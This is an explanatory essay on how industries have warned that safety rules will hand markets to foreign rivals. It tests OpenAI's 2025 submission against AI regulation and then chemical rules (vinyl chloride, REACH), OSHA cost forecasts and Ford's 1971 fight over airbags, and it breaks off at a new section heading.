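# "Foreign Rivals Will Win": How Industries Have Used National Competitiveness Against Safety Rules, and How Far to Believe AI Firms Who Say It

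## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Governments set safety rules to protect people from harms that businesses would otherwise leave them to bear, such as a poisoned river or a failed bank. Complying usually costs a business money, and a business with foreign competitors can object that it will lose sales to those that don't have to follow the rule. A competitiveness claim is the claim that a safety rule will cause a country's firms to lose business or technical leadership to foreign rivals. Chemical companies, carmakers, banks, oil and coal companies, and tobacco companies have all made it. AI companies, and many of the politicians who would have to regulate them, now make it about China.

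One example of the claim is the fifteen-page submission that OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, sent to the White House on 13 March 2025. The Trump administration had asked the public for ideas for the AI Action Plan it was drawing up. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the federal page that collects the responses, officials wanted policies to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", so respondents could guess which arguments officials would welcome.

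OpenAI objected to AI regulation by the American states, where it counted 781 AI bills introduced that year. It wrote that such laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, and "could impose burdensome compliance requirements that may hinder our economic competitiveness" and undermine national security. It said China would benefit from "regulatory arbitrage", the advantage of working under looser law. The company asked the federal government to override state rules on the security of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) and to protect developers from liability. In return, developers would voluntarily cooperate with federal testers.

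### Five links

That sounds like one assertion. It contains five, and the conclusion that the rule should go follows only if all of them hold:

1. The rule imposes a material cost or delay.
2. Foreign rivals escape it.
3. Business or technical leadership therefore passes to those rivals.
4. The loss is lasting, and it falls on the nation, not only on the firm.
5. No remedy would keep the rule while removing the disadvantage.

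OpenAI's case is much stronger on escape than on cost. The company gave no figure for the cost in dollars or in months of delay, and 781 is a count of proposals, most of which were never going to become law. It had a real argument on escape, since an American state can sue a company in San Francisco far more easily than one in Hangzhou.

OpenAI argued that leadership might pass to China, citing DeepSeek, the Chinese company that had just released its R1 model, as a sign that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". A given delay does matter more when the lead is smaller. But DeepSeek's progress can't show that state laws caused American firms to lose their lead, because DeepSeek narrowed the gap before those 781 bills could have bound anyone.

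The document's most alarming line, that "the race for AI is effectively over", describes what would happen if American developers lost the right to train on copyrighted works while Chinese developers kept using them. The company went no further than "may hinder" when describing the effects of state AI laws. A hurried reader could easily mistake the warning about copyright for one about safety rules.

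Remedies get the least attention. A complaint about a patchwork of state laws supports one binding federal rule as well as it supports having no binding rule. Google also wanted Washington to override the states, but Meyer (2025) noted in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that the company did not object to federal regulation as long as it focused on specific applications and did not hold developers responsible for misuse. OpenAI proposed that data centres in allied countries ban Chinese-made chips, along with Chinese models that threaten privacy and security. A government that can shut out a foreign model on security grounds could presumably also admit it only if it meets the safety rule. This condition would be harder to enforce for a model that anyone can download, but the option at least needed to be addressed.

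### Whom the rule binds, and what would have happened anyway

Whether foreign rivals escape a rule depends a good deal on what kind of rule it is. A product rule governs what may be sold in a market. If a country requires every egg in its shops to pass a salmonella test, the rule binds foreign farmers who want to sell there as firmly as domestic ones. A process rule governs how something is made, and it binds only producers in the country that sets it. If the country bans keeping hens in cages, its farmers have a real grievance if cheaper cage eggs can be imported. They have much less reason to complain about the salmonella test, at least in their home market.

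Legislators can sometimes replace a rule on how goods are produced with a rule on which goods can be sold. A ban on selling cage eggs, for example, applies to imported eggs as well as domestic ones. This is one reason to scrutinize any claim that nothing can be done about domestic producers' disadvantage.

If the cage ban does drive egg farming abroad, hens are no better off, because they are kept in cages in another country instead. When production and the harm it does move from a regulated country to a less regulated one, economists call it leakage. Leakage is a more serious objection to a rule than lost business alone, because the country loses business and also gets less of the protection it wanted.

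Suppose that ten in every hundred egg farms close in the three years after the ban. Some may have closed because feed became more expensive, people ate fewer eggs, or old farmers retired without heirs, though the farmers' union will blame the ban. The effect of a rule is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so researchers look for a stand-in. If a similar country with no ban lost eight farms in a hundred over the same period, the ban probably accounts for about two of the ten closures. Lobbyists on both sides usually offer before-and-after figures, which can't separate the closures caused by the ban from those that would have happened anyway.

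### Why plausible steps can add up to an implausible claim

Suppose each of the five links has a 60% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that the rule imposes a material cost is then 60%. The chance that it does so and rivals escape it is 36%. Adding the passage of business to those rivals brings the figure down to about 22%, adding a lasting national loss brings it to 13%, and adding the absence of any remedy brings it to 8%:

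0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.08

The whole claim can be unlikely even if each step is more likely than not, because the probabilities multiply. For the claim to reach even odds, each step would need a probability of about 87%.

The 60% figure is made up, though, so the result is not evidence that real competitiveness claims fail 92% of the time. Each step may be much more likely, and at 90% each the combined probability is 59%. One step being true also tends to make the others more likely. If a rule turns out to be crippling, for example, a loss of business becomes far more likely than it looked beforehand. Anyone who ignores this and gives each step the probability it seemed to have at the outset can make almost any forecast look absurd by splitting it into enough steps. Even an 8% chance of a terrible loss may deserve a lot of attention.

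Estimating each link separately shows which one most needs checking, which is hard to see when the claim is vague. If four links are each 90% likely and one is 20% likely, the whole claim is only 13% likely, and a little time spent on the doubtful link is more useful than much more time spent on the others. The link about remedies is different from the rest, because a firm can be right that a rule will make the country lose an industry and still be wrong that the rule must be dropped.

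*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) divides the AI version of the claim into three premises that must all hold. They are that a burst of unregulated speed wins a durable lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that getting there first brings more security than hasty deployment destroys. The first two overlap with the five links. The five links assume that winning is worthwhile, so the third premise is a useful addition when the rule exists to prevent a catastrophe. But the list doesn't separately cover whether rivals escape the rule or whether a remedy exists, which are often the easiest points to check.

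### A firm's loss and a nation's loss

Executives who warn about competitiveness tend to say "our" and mean the country's. Mark Zuckerberg's talking points for a 2018 Senate hearing, which Abiri quotes, described American tech companies as a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Anyone making this argument still has to show that harming Facebook would harm the United States.

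The best-known attack on talk of countries competing like companies is the economist Paul Krugman's essay *Competitiveness* (1994). Krugman argues that a company goes out of business if it can't pay its workers, suppliers and bondholders, but a country doesn't, so it has no bottom line in that sense. Coca-Cola and Pepsi are almost pure rivals, because Pepsi's workers buy only a negligible share of Coca-Cola's output. The United States and Japan also sell competing goods, but they are each other's customers and suppliers too. When Japan becomes more productive, Americans get a bigger market for their exports and better or cheaper imports.

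Krugman checked this against the national accounts. If foreign competition were lowering American living standards, Americans would have to keep cutting their export prices to sell abroad, and their purchasing power would grow more slowly than their output. From 1959 to 1973, output per hour grew by 1.85% a year and purchasing power per hour by 1.87%. From 1973 to 1990, when living standards stagnated and worry about Japan was widespread, the figures were 0.73% and 0.65%. Slower productivity growth at home explained 91% of the slowdown in purchasing power, so foreign competition could have caused very little of it.

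A firm can therefore lose its market because of a safety rule, badly hurting its shareholders and workers, while the country as a whole loses little. It can also be hard to say which country a firm belongs to. The American Prospect took up Robert Reich's puzzle "Who is Us?", which is whether an American company that does most of its hiring abroad matters more to the American economy than a foreign company that does most of its hiring in the United States.

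Benjamin Friedman replied to Krugman in The New York Review of Books in October 1994. He accepted most of the economics but raised two difficulties. First, a lead in an industry can reinforce itself, as Krugman's own research had shown. American dominance in aircraft began with military orders during the Second World War and the early Cold War, and it lasted after that advantage had gone because the country by then had skilled workers and engineers that others lacked. A temporary setback in such an industry might be hard to reverse. Second, relative strength matters even if it makes no difference to living standards, because "poor countries do not lead" in protecting other nations or influencing how they govern themselves.

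Atkinson (2022), in *Why America Should Compete to Win in Advanced Industries*, took a harder line, arguing that one country's gain in market share is another's loss because the world wants only so many jet aircraft and semiconductors in any given year. These industries also pay well, with average wages in seven of them 60% higher than in seven lower-value ones. The wage gap is a good reason to want the jobs, but it doesn't show that a country grows poorer whenever its share slips, because much of the benefit of a technology goes to the people who use it. Krugman (2025), in *Europe's Tech Lag*, made this point by comparing California and Texas. Output per worker grew far faster in California between 1998 and 2024, largely because of the tech industry, yet Texans don't worry about it. If tech firms compete, their gains reach customers everywhere through lower prices.

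Krugman and his critics disagree less about power, however, than the titles of their work suggest. His 1994 essay acknowledged that countries compete for status and power. In a 2026 column quoted in AlterNet's *US allies facing dire threat MAGA isn’t telling you about*, he wrote that Europe should worry about the geopolitical implications of American and Chinese leadership in advanced technology.

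OpenAI cited "economic competitiveness" and "national security" in the same sentence, but they need separate evidence. A fall in OpenAI's market share would not establish either. The security argument is harder to dismiss because it could hold even if Americans lost no money. But it needs proof that the lead at stake, which may be a matter of months, would lead to lasting power.

### Whether a claim came true, and whether it was strategic

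People who look back at old warnings often confuse whether a warning came true with whether it was strategic. A warning may prove true, partly true or false, or it may be impossible to tell. "Partly true" covers forecasts that got the direction right but the size wrong, and those where the firm suffered but the nation did not. A claim is strategic if somebody made it because it helped to defeat a rule, whether or not they believed it.

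A claim made for strategic reasons may still be right. The egg farmers' union might, for example, hire a consultant to predict a surge in imports and release the report the week before parliament votes on the cage ban. Its motive would be obvious, but the prediction could well be correct if cage eggs from a neighbouring country cost a third less and nothing stops them at the border.

Sincere claims go wrong just as easily, especially when they suit the speaker. Krugman's essay gives the example of Lester Thurow, an economist who blamed trade deficits for a 6% fall in American real wages. By Thurow's figures, the deficits had pushed a million workers out of manufacturing jobs that paid 30% more than the service jobs they moved to. In a workforce of well over 100 million, that would lower the average wage by less than 0.3%, about a twentieth of the fall he wanted to explain. Krugman didn't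 accuse him of lying. He guessed that people like Thurow wanted to believe in international competition so much that they felt no urge to check.

Businesses can misjudge their own burdens in much the same way. *The Tolerable Cost of European Union Regulation* (Fooks and Mills, 2017) reviewed research on British business surveys and found that firms may overstate what regulation costs them for several innocent reasons, including misunderstanding what a rule requires or seeing the immediate expense and missing later savings. People then repeat large totals without much scrutiny. During the Brexit campaign, the Leave side said that EU regulation cost Britain £33.3 billion a year. A think tank had reached that number by adding up forecasts from government impact assessments, and many of those who repeated it had no reason to doubt it.

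Politicians and economists also talk this way for effect. Bill Clinton sold the spending cuts and tax rises of 1993 as a way to make America competitive, though Krugman thought the real case for cutting the deficit was a duller one about domestic investment. Krugman admitted using the same trick for causes he favoured.

OpenAI's submission gives some reason to suspect that its argument was strategic. Meyer pointed out that the company had been "loudly calling for AI legislation a year or two ago", and that the leading firms had already agreed under President Biden to most of the voluntary testing it now offered. OpenAI was also writing to officials who had already said what they wanted. But DeepSeek's model had appeared in the meantime, and a company could honestly conclude from it that its lead over Chinese competitors was smaller than it had thought. Even proof of bad faith would not settle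 whether state laws would help China.

Many past warnings belong under "cannot be told", often because legislators heeded them and dropped the bill, so nobody found out whether the predicted ruin would have followed. The forecasts that can be tested come mostly from fights the industry lost, and legislators may have been most willing to override the warnings that looked weakest. A run of false alarms among the tested forecasts is still evidence about the untested ones, but weaker evidence than a simple count would suggest.

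## Checking the cost forecast: the chemical industry

The first link in a competitiveness claim, that the rule imposes a material cost, usually rests on a forecast. Readers can ask who paid for the forecast, what it counts, and whether it allows for companies finding cheaper ways to comply. Once the rule has been in force for a few years, researchers can also compare the forecast (the ex ante estimate) with an estimate based on what companies actually spent (the ex post estimate).

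Two of the most quoted forecasts concern chemicals, one made in the United States in 1974 and the other in Germany in 2002 and 2003. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little calculated both.

### Vinyl chloride

Chemical plants turn vinyl chloride, a gas, into PVC, the plastic in pipes, flooring and cable insulation. In January 1974 the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich told the US government that three men who had worked at its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a rare liver cancer that struck no more than 20 to 30 Americans a year. Other companies then found cases of their own. When a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, reviewed the evidence in *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), it counted 13 dead workers.

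The industry had been working to a limit of 500 parts of vinyl chloride per million parts of air (ppm). In April 1974 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, imposed an emergency limit of 50 ppm. Four days later, a laboratory working for the manufacturers reported that mice developed the same cancer at 50 ppm. OSHA then proposed that workers should breathe no detectable vinyl chloride, but in October it settled on a limit of 1 ppm, averaged over an eight-hour day.

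Companies replied that they could not comply. In March the Manufacturing Chemists' Association had described any limit below 50 ppm as "liquidation of a major industry", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign that collects failed industry predictions. In July a representative of Hooker Chemical predicted at least 50,000 job losses. When the final rule came out, the tyre company Firestone announced that the rule would "throw 2 million jobs down the drain", according to *It's an Outrage* (Lincoln, 2013), written for the consumer group Public Citizen.

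A figure of that size had come from a study that the Society of the Plastics Industry, a trade association, commissioned from the consultants Arthur D. Little. They estimated that the country could lose 1.7 to 2.2 million jobs and $65–90 billion of production a year. They assumed that every PVC plant in the United States would shut immediately and that customers would find hardly any substitutes within the first year, according to *Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened* (1974) in the trade magazine Electronic Packaging and Production.

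Arthur D. Little used an input-output model, based on a table of how much each industry buys from every other. In the model, removing PVC halts production by the makers of cable, flooring and car upholstery, then by the builders and carmakers who buy from them, and so on through the economy. Only about 6,500 people made vinyl chloride and PVC in the United States, so the study's forecast amounted to roughly 300 lost jobs for each of these workers.

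The consultants assumed a shutdown, so their estimate can't help a legislator decide whether the rule would cause one. It may be a fair estimate of what would happen if PVC suddenly disappeared, but Firestone left out that condition and presented the estimate as a prediction.

The method gives huge figures for almost any interruption in the supply of a basic material. During the oil and gas shortages of the 1970s, another group of companies hired the same firm, Arthur D. Little, to estimate the damage from a 15% fall in the output of organic chemicals. The firm's *United States petrochemical industry impact analysis* put the loss at 1.6 to 1.8 million jobs.

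So the forecast depended on whether plants would have to close, and the evidence that they would was mostly the companies' own claims. On behalf of the producers, the president of Goodrich's chemical subsidiary had proposed an average of 10 ppm by October 1976, so the dispute was over the further cut from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. Goodrich also testified that it had cut average exposure in several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm in a few months. The Second Circuit pointed out that the industry had also called the 50 ppm limit impossible, and had then made "vast improvements" within weeks.

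The consultants OSHA hired, Foster D. Snell, were nearly as pessimistic as the industry. The firm gathered its information mainly by visiting plants and companies. It doubted that PVC plants could get below an average of 10 to 15 ppm, close to what the producers had offered. It expected the price of vinyl chloride to rise by about 4% if the plants that made the gas cut exposure to 2–5 ppm, and by about 72% if they had to cut it to undetectable levels. Even a forecast that an industry hasn't paid for can reflect its view of what is possible, since often nobody else knows how the plants work.

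OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit anyway. It conceded that plants would not reach that level for every job in the near future, and required them to give workers respirators where engineering controls did not meet the limit. This further weakened the assumption that plants would shut down, because a plant that missed the limit could keep running if its workers wore respirators.

Companies complied largely by stopping leaks. *PVC makers move to mop up monomer emissions* (1975), an article in the magazine Chemical Engineering, described companies replacing leaky threaded pipe joints and washing out reactors with high-pressure water, so that workers less often had to open the reactors and scrape off the plastic by hand. Many companies were also moving to larger reactors, which have fewer places to leak. They did this mainly to raise output, so it would be wrong to count the full cost of those reactors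 as a cost of the rule.

OSHA had expected most of this, but it did not foresee a better way of removing the gas left in the finished plastic. *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Stripping of PVC Resins*, by a Goodrich engineer named Krause, describes this gas as a major source of workers' exposure, with concentrations of up to 30,000 ppm at some points in the process. Goodrich's solution was a tall column in which wet resin flows down while steam rises through it and carries off the vinyl chloride, which the plant collects and reuses. The company announced the process in August 1975, ten months after OSHA issued the rule. B.F. Goodrich's *Progress in Vinyl Chloride Containment* (1975) reports that by December it was installing the columns in all its PVC plants.

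Twenty years later, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment compared the forecasts with the results in *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995). Based on a survey of the companies, it put the industry's actual spending at $228–278 million. The most credible forecast, from OSHA's consultant, had been about $1 billion. The industry complied fully within 18 months. Its production capacity shrank only modestly, and the office found little evidence of financial strain.

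The rule did hurt some plants. Uniroyal decided to close its decades-old PVC plant in Painesville, Ohio, blaming the "exceedingly large capital expenditures" that OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency required. Chemical Engineering reported that a few other small, old plants were struggling because the new controls didn't fit their equipment or weren't worth the money. A warning that the rule would close some old plants would have been correct.

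American producers could also have made a reasonable argument about foreign rivals. The limit was a process rule, and although Sweden adopted the same 1 ppm, most other countries were moving toward limits of 5 to 25 ppm. The companies would still have needed to show that the difference cost them enough to matter. That would have been difficult, because compliance cost a quarter of what was forecast and a new process recovered raw material.

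### REACH

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals), took effect in 2007. Until then, companies had to provide little information about any chemical that had been on the market before 1981, and governments had to prove that a substance was dangerous. Under REACH, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, which may mean paying for tests. For some of the most hazardous substances, companies also need permission for each use.

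The Federation of German Industries (BDI) hired Arthur D. Little to estimate the damage while the law was still being drafted. In the firm's worst case, Germany would lose 2.35 million jobs, over 20% of its industrial production and 6.4% of its gross value added, according to ChemSec's *Industry predicted the costs of REACH* (2019). A later version, which the BDI presented in Brussels in September 2003, put the number of jobs at risk at 1.7 million. The federation's director, Ludolf von Wartenberg, warned that many companies would have to relocate outside Europe (Carstens, *Chemicals policy 'threatens German jobs'*, 2003).

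The entire EU chemical industry employed only about 1.2 million people in 2000, so most of the predicted German losses had to come from the industry's customers. As with PVC, the consultants assumed that materials would disappear from the market. They expected testing costs to make many substances unprofitable, especially those sold in small amounts, and producers to withdraw them. Makers of textiles, cars and electronics would then lose ingredients they needed and produce less, and the losses would spread to their own customers. The consultants also expected harm from delayed product launches and the disclosure of trade secrets.

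The European Commission's *Extended Impact Assessment* (2003) set out the main objection to this reasoning. If the tests on a dye cost €100,000 and textile mills would lose €1 million without it, the mills have good reason to accept a higher price or pay for the tests themselves. The dye then stays on sale, and the loss is €100,000. Producers are therefore likely to withdraw mostly substances that customers can easily replace. Using its own model, the Commission predicted that 1–2% of substances would disappear, accounting for 0.5% of the market by value.

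The Commission admitted that the argument may fail when a substance has hundreds of small buyers or when buyers keep their recipes secret. The producer may then never learn how much the substance is worth to them and may drop it anyway. The two sides' real disagreement was over how often this would happen, which neither could observe in 2003. The Commission also had an interest in getting its proposal adopted.

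Others attacked Arthur D. Little's work more bluntly. Carstens reported that the German government and a group of leading German economists had dismissed an earlier version as flawed in its approach. In a study for a European Parliament committee, the firm also forecast a 2.9% loss of GDP and a 24.7% loss of production. According to CORDIS's *REACH to stifle innovation, hears Parliament committee*, several members objected to the study's method and remit because it had to leave out any benefits to health or the environment. A cost forecast can reasonably leave out benefits, as long as nobody uses it alone to judge whether the law is worthwhile.

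#### What the final law cost

Nobody can test these forecasts directly, because the version of the law they were based on never took effect. The Commission published a draft in 2003 and received about 6,400 comments, and almost all the German ones were hostile. It then exempted polymers, the large molecules that make up plastics, until it could find a practical way to choose which ones to register. It also reduced testing for substances sold in amounts of 1 to 10 tonnes a year and cut back the safety reports that companies had to write. These changes covered the substances that industry had said it was most likely to withdraw. The warnings may have been exaggerated and still have helped make the law cheaper, in which case lobbying explains part of the gap between forecast and outcome.

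Official estimates also changed. In 2002 a study for the Commission put the maximum cost to business at €7 billion, and in May 2003 the Commission conceded that the cost could be €26 billion higher. After softening the draft, it forecast direct costs to the chemical industry of €2.3 billion over 11 years.

Companies finished registering existing substances in 2018. ChemSec, a Swedish group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, put the total cost of registration at about €3 billion, or 0.048% of the industry's sales over the period. It compared this with a forecast of €20–30 billion from Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, and concluded that the industry had been wrong.

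The comparison isn't fair, because Cefic's figure was for the total cost of REACH and ChemSec's is for registration alone. The total would also include applying for permission to use hazardous substances, reformulating products and doing without chemicals that producers withdrew. ChemSec calls registration the main cost for the chemical industry, so it's hard to believe that the other costs came to another €17–27 billion. But no one seems to have added them up. The European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015) did not estimate the total but recommended that someone do so. *Development of REACH* (Ciatti, Vencovsky and colleagues, 2021), a review for the German Environment Agency, found that researchers still knew little about the investment and trade that companies had forgone.

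ChemSec's numbers also show that registration alone cost about 30% more than the Commission had forecast for all the industry's direct costs. The 2015 study had partly predicted this overrun. It estimated that registering substances sold in amounts of 10 to 100 tonnes could cost up to €1,136 million if authorities were slow to accept cheaper computer-based substitutes for laboratory tests. The original forecast was €581 million.

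#### Competitiveness and innovation

The job forecasts were much less accurate than the cost forecasts. Germany did not lose the forecast 1.7 million jobs to REACH, and the reviewers found no study linking the law to job losses anywhere in Europe. Employment in the EU chemical industry did fall, from 1.37 million in 2003 to 1.16 million in 2013, but it fell more before 2009, when companies had yet to pay most of the registration costs, than it did afterwards.

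About two thirds of the companies surveyed for the 2015 study saw no effect on their international competitiveness. Among the rest, manufacturers and importers mostly reported harm, while suppliers of finished articles were more likely to report a benefit. Small firms felt the costs more than large ones. Surveys like this can overstate harm, because companies that dislike a law have a reason to complain about it, or understate it, because they miss companies that have closed.

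One modelling study found a "negligible decline" in exports compared with what they would have been without the rules. Ciatti and colleagues, who reviewed the study, did not consider the results conclusive.

Raw market shares are much less informative. The EU's share of world chemical sales fell from 32% in 1995 to 15% in 2015, but the decline began twelve years before REACH took effect, and European sales rose from €458 billion to €519 billion between 2005 and 2015. Europe's share shrank largely because sales grew faster in the rest of the world, above all in China.

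The evidence on innovation gives the industry more support. Nearly half of the companies in the 2015 study had moved research staff or money into compliance, and about a third said they now took longer to bring products to market. Research activity rose at 26% of the companies that answered by telephone, but only 10% of those that answered online reported bigger research budgets. Many companies saw the extra research, such as finding a replacement for a restricted ingredient, as work they did only to satisfy the law, and did not think it improved their products. The Commission had hoped in 2003 that REACH would encourage innovation. The law did redirect some research towards safer substances, but there is little sign that it gave European companies an edge over foreign ones.

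#### Where foreign competition came in

In its study for the Parliament, Arthur D. Little argued that REACH could stimulate innovation only if the whole world adopted the same rules, because otherwise foreign rivals could keep selling products without the added costs.

This objection only partly applies to REACH, because registration works largely as a product rule, so a Chinese producer's importer must register a substance just as a German manufacturer must. But there are two gaps. A company in Europe needs permission to use certain hazardous substances to make, say, a coated machine part, while an importer needs no permission to bring in the same part made with the same substance. European exporters also compete with foreign companies that don't sell to Europe and so don't pay for registration. The Commission acknowledged in 2003 that it had no statistics on the number of these rivals.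 It thought the costs were too small to matter compared with wages and exchange rates, and hoped that other countries would copy the law. South Korea later modelled its own law on REACH and China adopted parts of the approach, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

### The plant closures of the 2020s

European chemical companies have since run into much more serious trouble. By Cefic's count in early 2026, the closures announced since 2022 amounted to roughly a tenth of Europe's production capacity. The industry has used the closures to argue for simpler regulation, including a simpler REACH. In July 2025 the Commission published an action plan for the industry along with proposals to relax rules on labelling, cosmetics and fertilisers. It also planned to propose a revision of REACH by the end of that year but missed the date.

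Energy is the more obvious cause. Chemical plants use natural gas as both fuel and raw material, and Russia cut its deliveries to Europe in 2022. Mario Draghi's 2024 competitiveness report to the European Commission found that European companies were paying four to five times as much for gas as American ones. Chinese companies have also built so many new plants for basic chemicals that they have a surplus to export. Ciatti and colleagues had already reported in 2021 that European producers paid more for energy and raw materials than rivals in the United States and the Middle East, and more for labour and capital than those in China.

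The timing of the closures doesn't fit REACH well, since the last big registration deadline passed in 2018. The type of plant doesn't fit well either, because many of those closing are large units making basic petrochemicals, which companies sell in such quantities that registration costs almost nothing per tonne. If REACH were driving the closures, small producers of speciality chemicals should be closing first, because they must recover testing costs from much smaller sales.

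European regulation may still have contributed to the closures. Chemical companies also pay for their carbon emissions, and uncertainty about which substances the EU will restrict next could put off an investor already worried about gas prices. A cost that was bearable in 2015 may be harder to bear when a plant is losing money. But anyone who cites the closures against REACH needs to show that a simpler law would have kept some of these plants open, and the cost figures make that unlikely for a plant whose main problem is the price of gas.

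### How often cost forecasts are wrong

Two famous cases can't show how far forecasts usually miss. The Office of Technology Assessment looked at eight OSHA rules in all, and in four of them it could compare a forecast of cost with later spending fairly closely:

| Rule | Forecast | Actual spending | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | Companies complied far more cheaply than the consultant expected |
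| Cotton dust, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Textile mills were replacing old machinery |
| Lead in smelters, 1978 | $150 million of investment | At most $20 million by early 1994 | Most smelters did not meet the limit |
| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $24 million a year | Modestly more | Many hospitals went well below the limit |

Three of the four forecasts were much too high, but for different reasons. The cotton mills modernised because foreign competition was growing, and the new machines happened to produce less dust as well as more cloth, so the competition made the safety rule cheaper to meet.

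The lead smelters spent little because they relied on respirators and hygiene instead of rebuilding their plants. In 1994 most of them still exceeded even the old limit, which was four times as high as the new one, so their low spending doesn't show that the rule was cheap to obey. Many small smelters had also left the business after the price of lead collapsed and environmental and safety costs rose, and the office thought considerably more would have left if the industry had spent what OSHA expected. Anyone who cites a low cost measured after a rule took effect should therefore check that companies did what the rule required.

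OSHA also had a reason to make high cost estimates. Its analysts had to show that an industry could afford a rule, and the safest way was to show that it could afford conventional equipment, such as more ventilation, rather than guess the cheapest method that companies would eventually find. When OSHA limited formaldehyde in foundries in 1987, it assumed that foundries would mostly install ventilation and enclosures, but most switched to resins that gave off less formaldehyde.

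Broader comparisons are less one-sided. The economists Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson compared forecast and actual costs for 25 rules. The forecasts were too high for 12 rules, just under half, and too low for 6. Morgenstern's 34 comparisons from 2018 include fuel credits that cost far more than forecast. Fraas and co-authors reviewed the evidence again in 2021.

The economist David Simpson has argued that averages can mislead here. Researchers often divide each forecast by the actual cost and average the ratios, and a result above one seems to show that forecasters exaggerate. Suppose an agency forecasts a cost of $100 million for each of two rules, and one ends up costing $50 million and the other $200 million. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their average is 1.25, which suggests that the agency overestimated by a quarter. In fact it forecast $200 million in total, and the rules cost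 $250 million. Errors of the same proportion in each direction push the average ratio above one, because an overestimate can raise the ratio without limit while an underestimate can only lower it towards zero.

These studies mostly test regulators' estimates. An agency has to defend its figures in court and wants its rule to survive, whereas a trade association usually wants the rule weakened. For vinyl chloride, the industry warned of liquidation and OSHA's consultant forecast a cost of $1 billion, but the actual cost was about a quarter of that. Industry forecasts are probably too high more often than official ones, and by more, but the systematic studies don't measure how much.

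The evidence on industry forecasts comes mostly from campaigners, who choose cases to make a point. ChemSec wants stricter chemicals laws, and the Cry Wolf Project, as its name suggests, looks for false alarms. Lincoln added up predictions about eight American measures and got 55.8 million jobs lost or threatened, of which 43 million came from a single claim about removing lead from petrol. The quotations may be accurate, and the predictions as bad as they look, but a list of failures can't show how many other warnings came true. To find the failure rate, someone would have to check every forecast an industry made over some period, including the ones nobody remembers.

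## Checking whether the rule also binds foreign rivals: cars and ozone-depleting chemicals

A company that warns about foreign rivals usually implies that the rule won't apply to those rivals. This is the second link in a competitiveness claim, and often the quickest to check, because coverage is written into the law. If rivals do escape the rule, the fifth link is whether governments could extend it to them instead of dropping it. In the early 1970s, American carmakers complained about rules that already covered imports. American makers of ozone-depleting chemicals had a stronger complaint, which governments addressed by signing a treaty.

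### What Ford told Nixon

The Clean Air Act of 1970 ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) by 90% by model year 1975, and to make a similar cut in nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, a year later. William Ruckelshaus, who headed the Environmental Protection Agency, noted in a decision reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) that the law covered cars "sold in this country". It was a product rule that applied wherever the car was made, so a Toyota had to pass the same test as a Ford. Volvo was the first company to ask for an extra year. The safety standards the Department of Transportation was then writing also applied to imports.

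On 27 April 1971, Ford's chairman, Henry Ford II, and its president, Lee Iacocca, complained about these rules to Nixon in the Oval Office, and Nixon secretly taped them. According to the transcript in PBS's *Rollover*, Henry Ford said the rules would make American cars so expensive that people would buy foreign ones. He conceded that foreign makers "have got to do the same thing", but said they paid half the wages. Iacocca claimed a wider gap, saying the Japanese would install whatever the law demanded at "a buck fifty an hour" while Ford was paying seven dollars.

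This argument is partly right. Suppose a safety device takes ten hours of work. It would cost a Japanese company $15 in wages and Ford $70, so the cost gap between their cars would widen by $55 even though both companies obeyed the same rule. But wages cause that gap, and it would widen in the same way if Ford added a better heater. Ford had also found a way to narrow the gap by making parts overseas. Iacocca told Nixon that the engines, transmissions and axles for the Pinto, the company's cheapest car, were made there.

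Ford's figures didn't fit together very well either. He expected the price of a Pinto, then $1,919, to rise by about half in three years, and said inflation was not the main reason. Later in the meeting he put the cost of the safety and emission rules at $430 a car, less than half of that increase.

To show how serious the threat was, Iacocca said that foreign cars had 15% of the American market and about 27% on the West Coast, and that 91% of radios sold in the country came from Japan. Ford plainly had strong competitors, but foreign companies had made all these gains before either the airbag rule or the 1975 emission limits took effect, so those rules could hardly have helped them.

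The two men mostly wanted relief from a rule that would have required cars built after August 1973 to have "passive restraints", devices that protect people who haven't fastened a seat belt. In practice this meant airbags. Three days later Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman telephoned the Transportation Secretary, John Volpe, and told him to suspend the rule. In Frontline's *Conversation with Sec. Volpe*, a transcript of the call, Ehrlichman explains that the companies had convinced Nixon the rule was a bad idea, and that they were "basically our friends". Volpe, who had fought health regulations himself as a businessman, was not impressed and said, "In industry you fight for anything you can get."

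The White House memos in Frontline's *Nixon & Detroit* (2002) give more reason for doubt. According to one, General Motors (GM) and Chrysler disliked the rule but had agreed to it, while Ford and American Motors were fighting it. All four companies faced the same Japanese competitors, so Japanese competition doesn't explain why they disagreed. GM's chairman did later complain to Nixon as well. In September 1971 industry leaders privately told the White House that a revised deadline was "entirely acceptable", but that for political purposes they would tell the public they had wanted a later one.

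That deadline was August 1975, but the government did not keep to it. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, a 1977 version of the rule delayed the start to model year 1982. The Reagan administration then tried to drop the requirement altogether, but the Supreme Court ruled against the administration in 1983. Congress later made airbags compulsory in all new cars from model year 1998.

The delay provides a rough check on the warning. Nixon gave Ford the relief it asked for, but Japanese companies still gained ground. They had about a fifth of the American car market by 1980, before any carmaker had to fit an airbag.

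### The engine that met the limits

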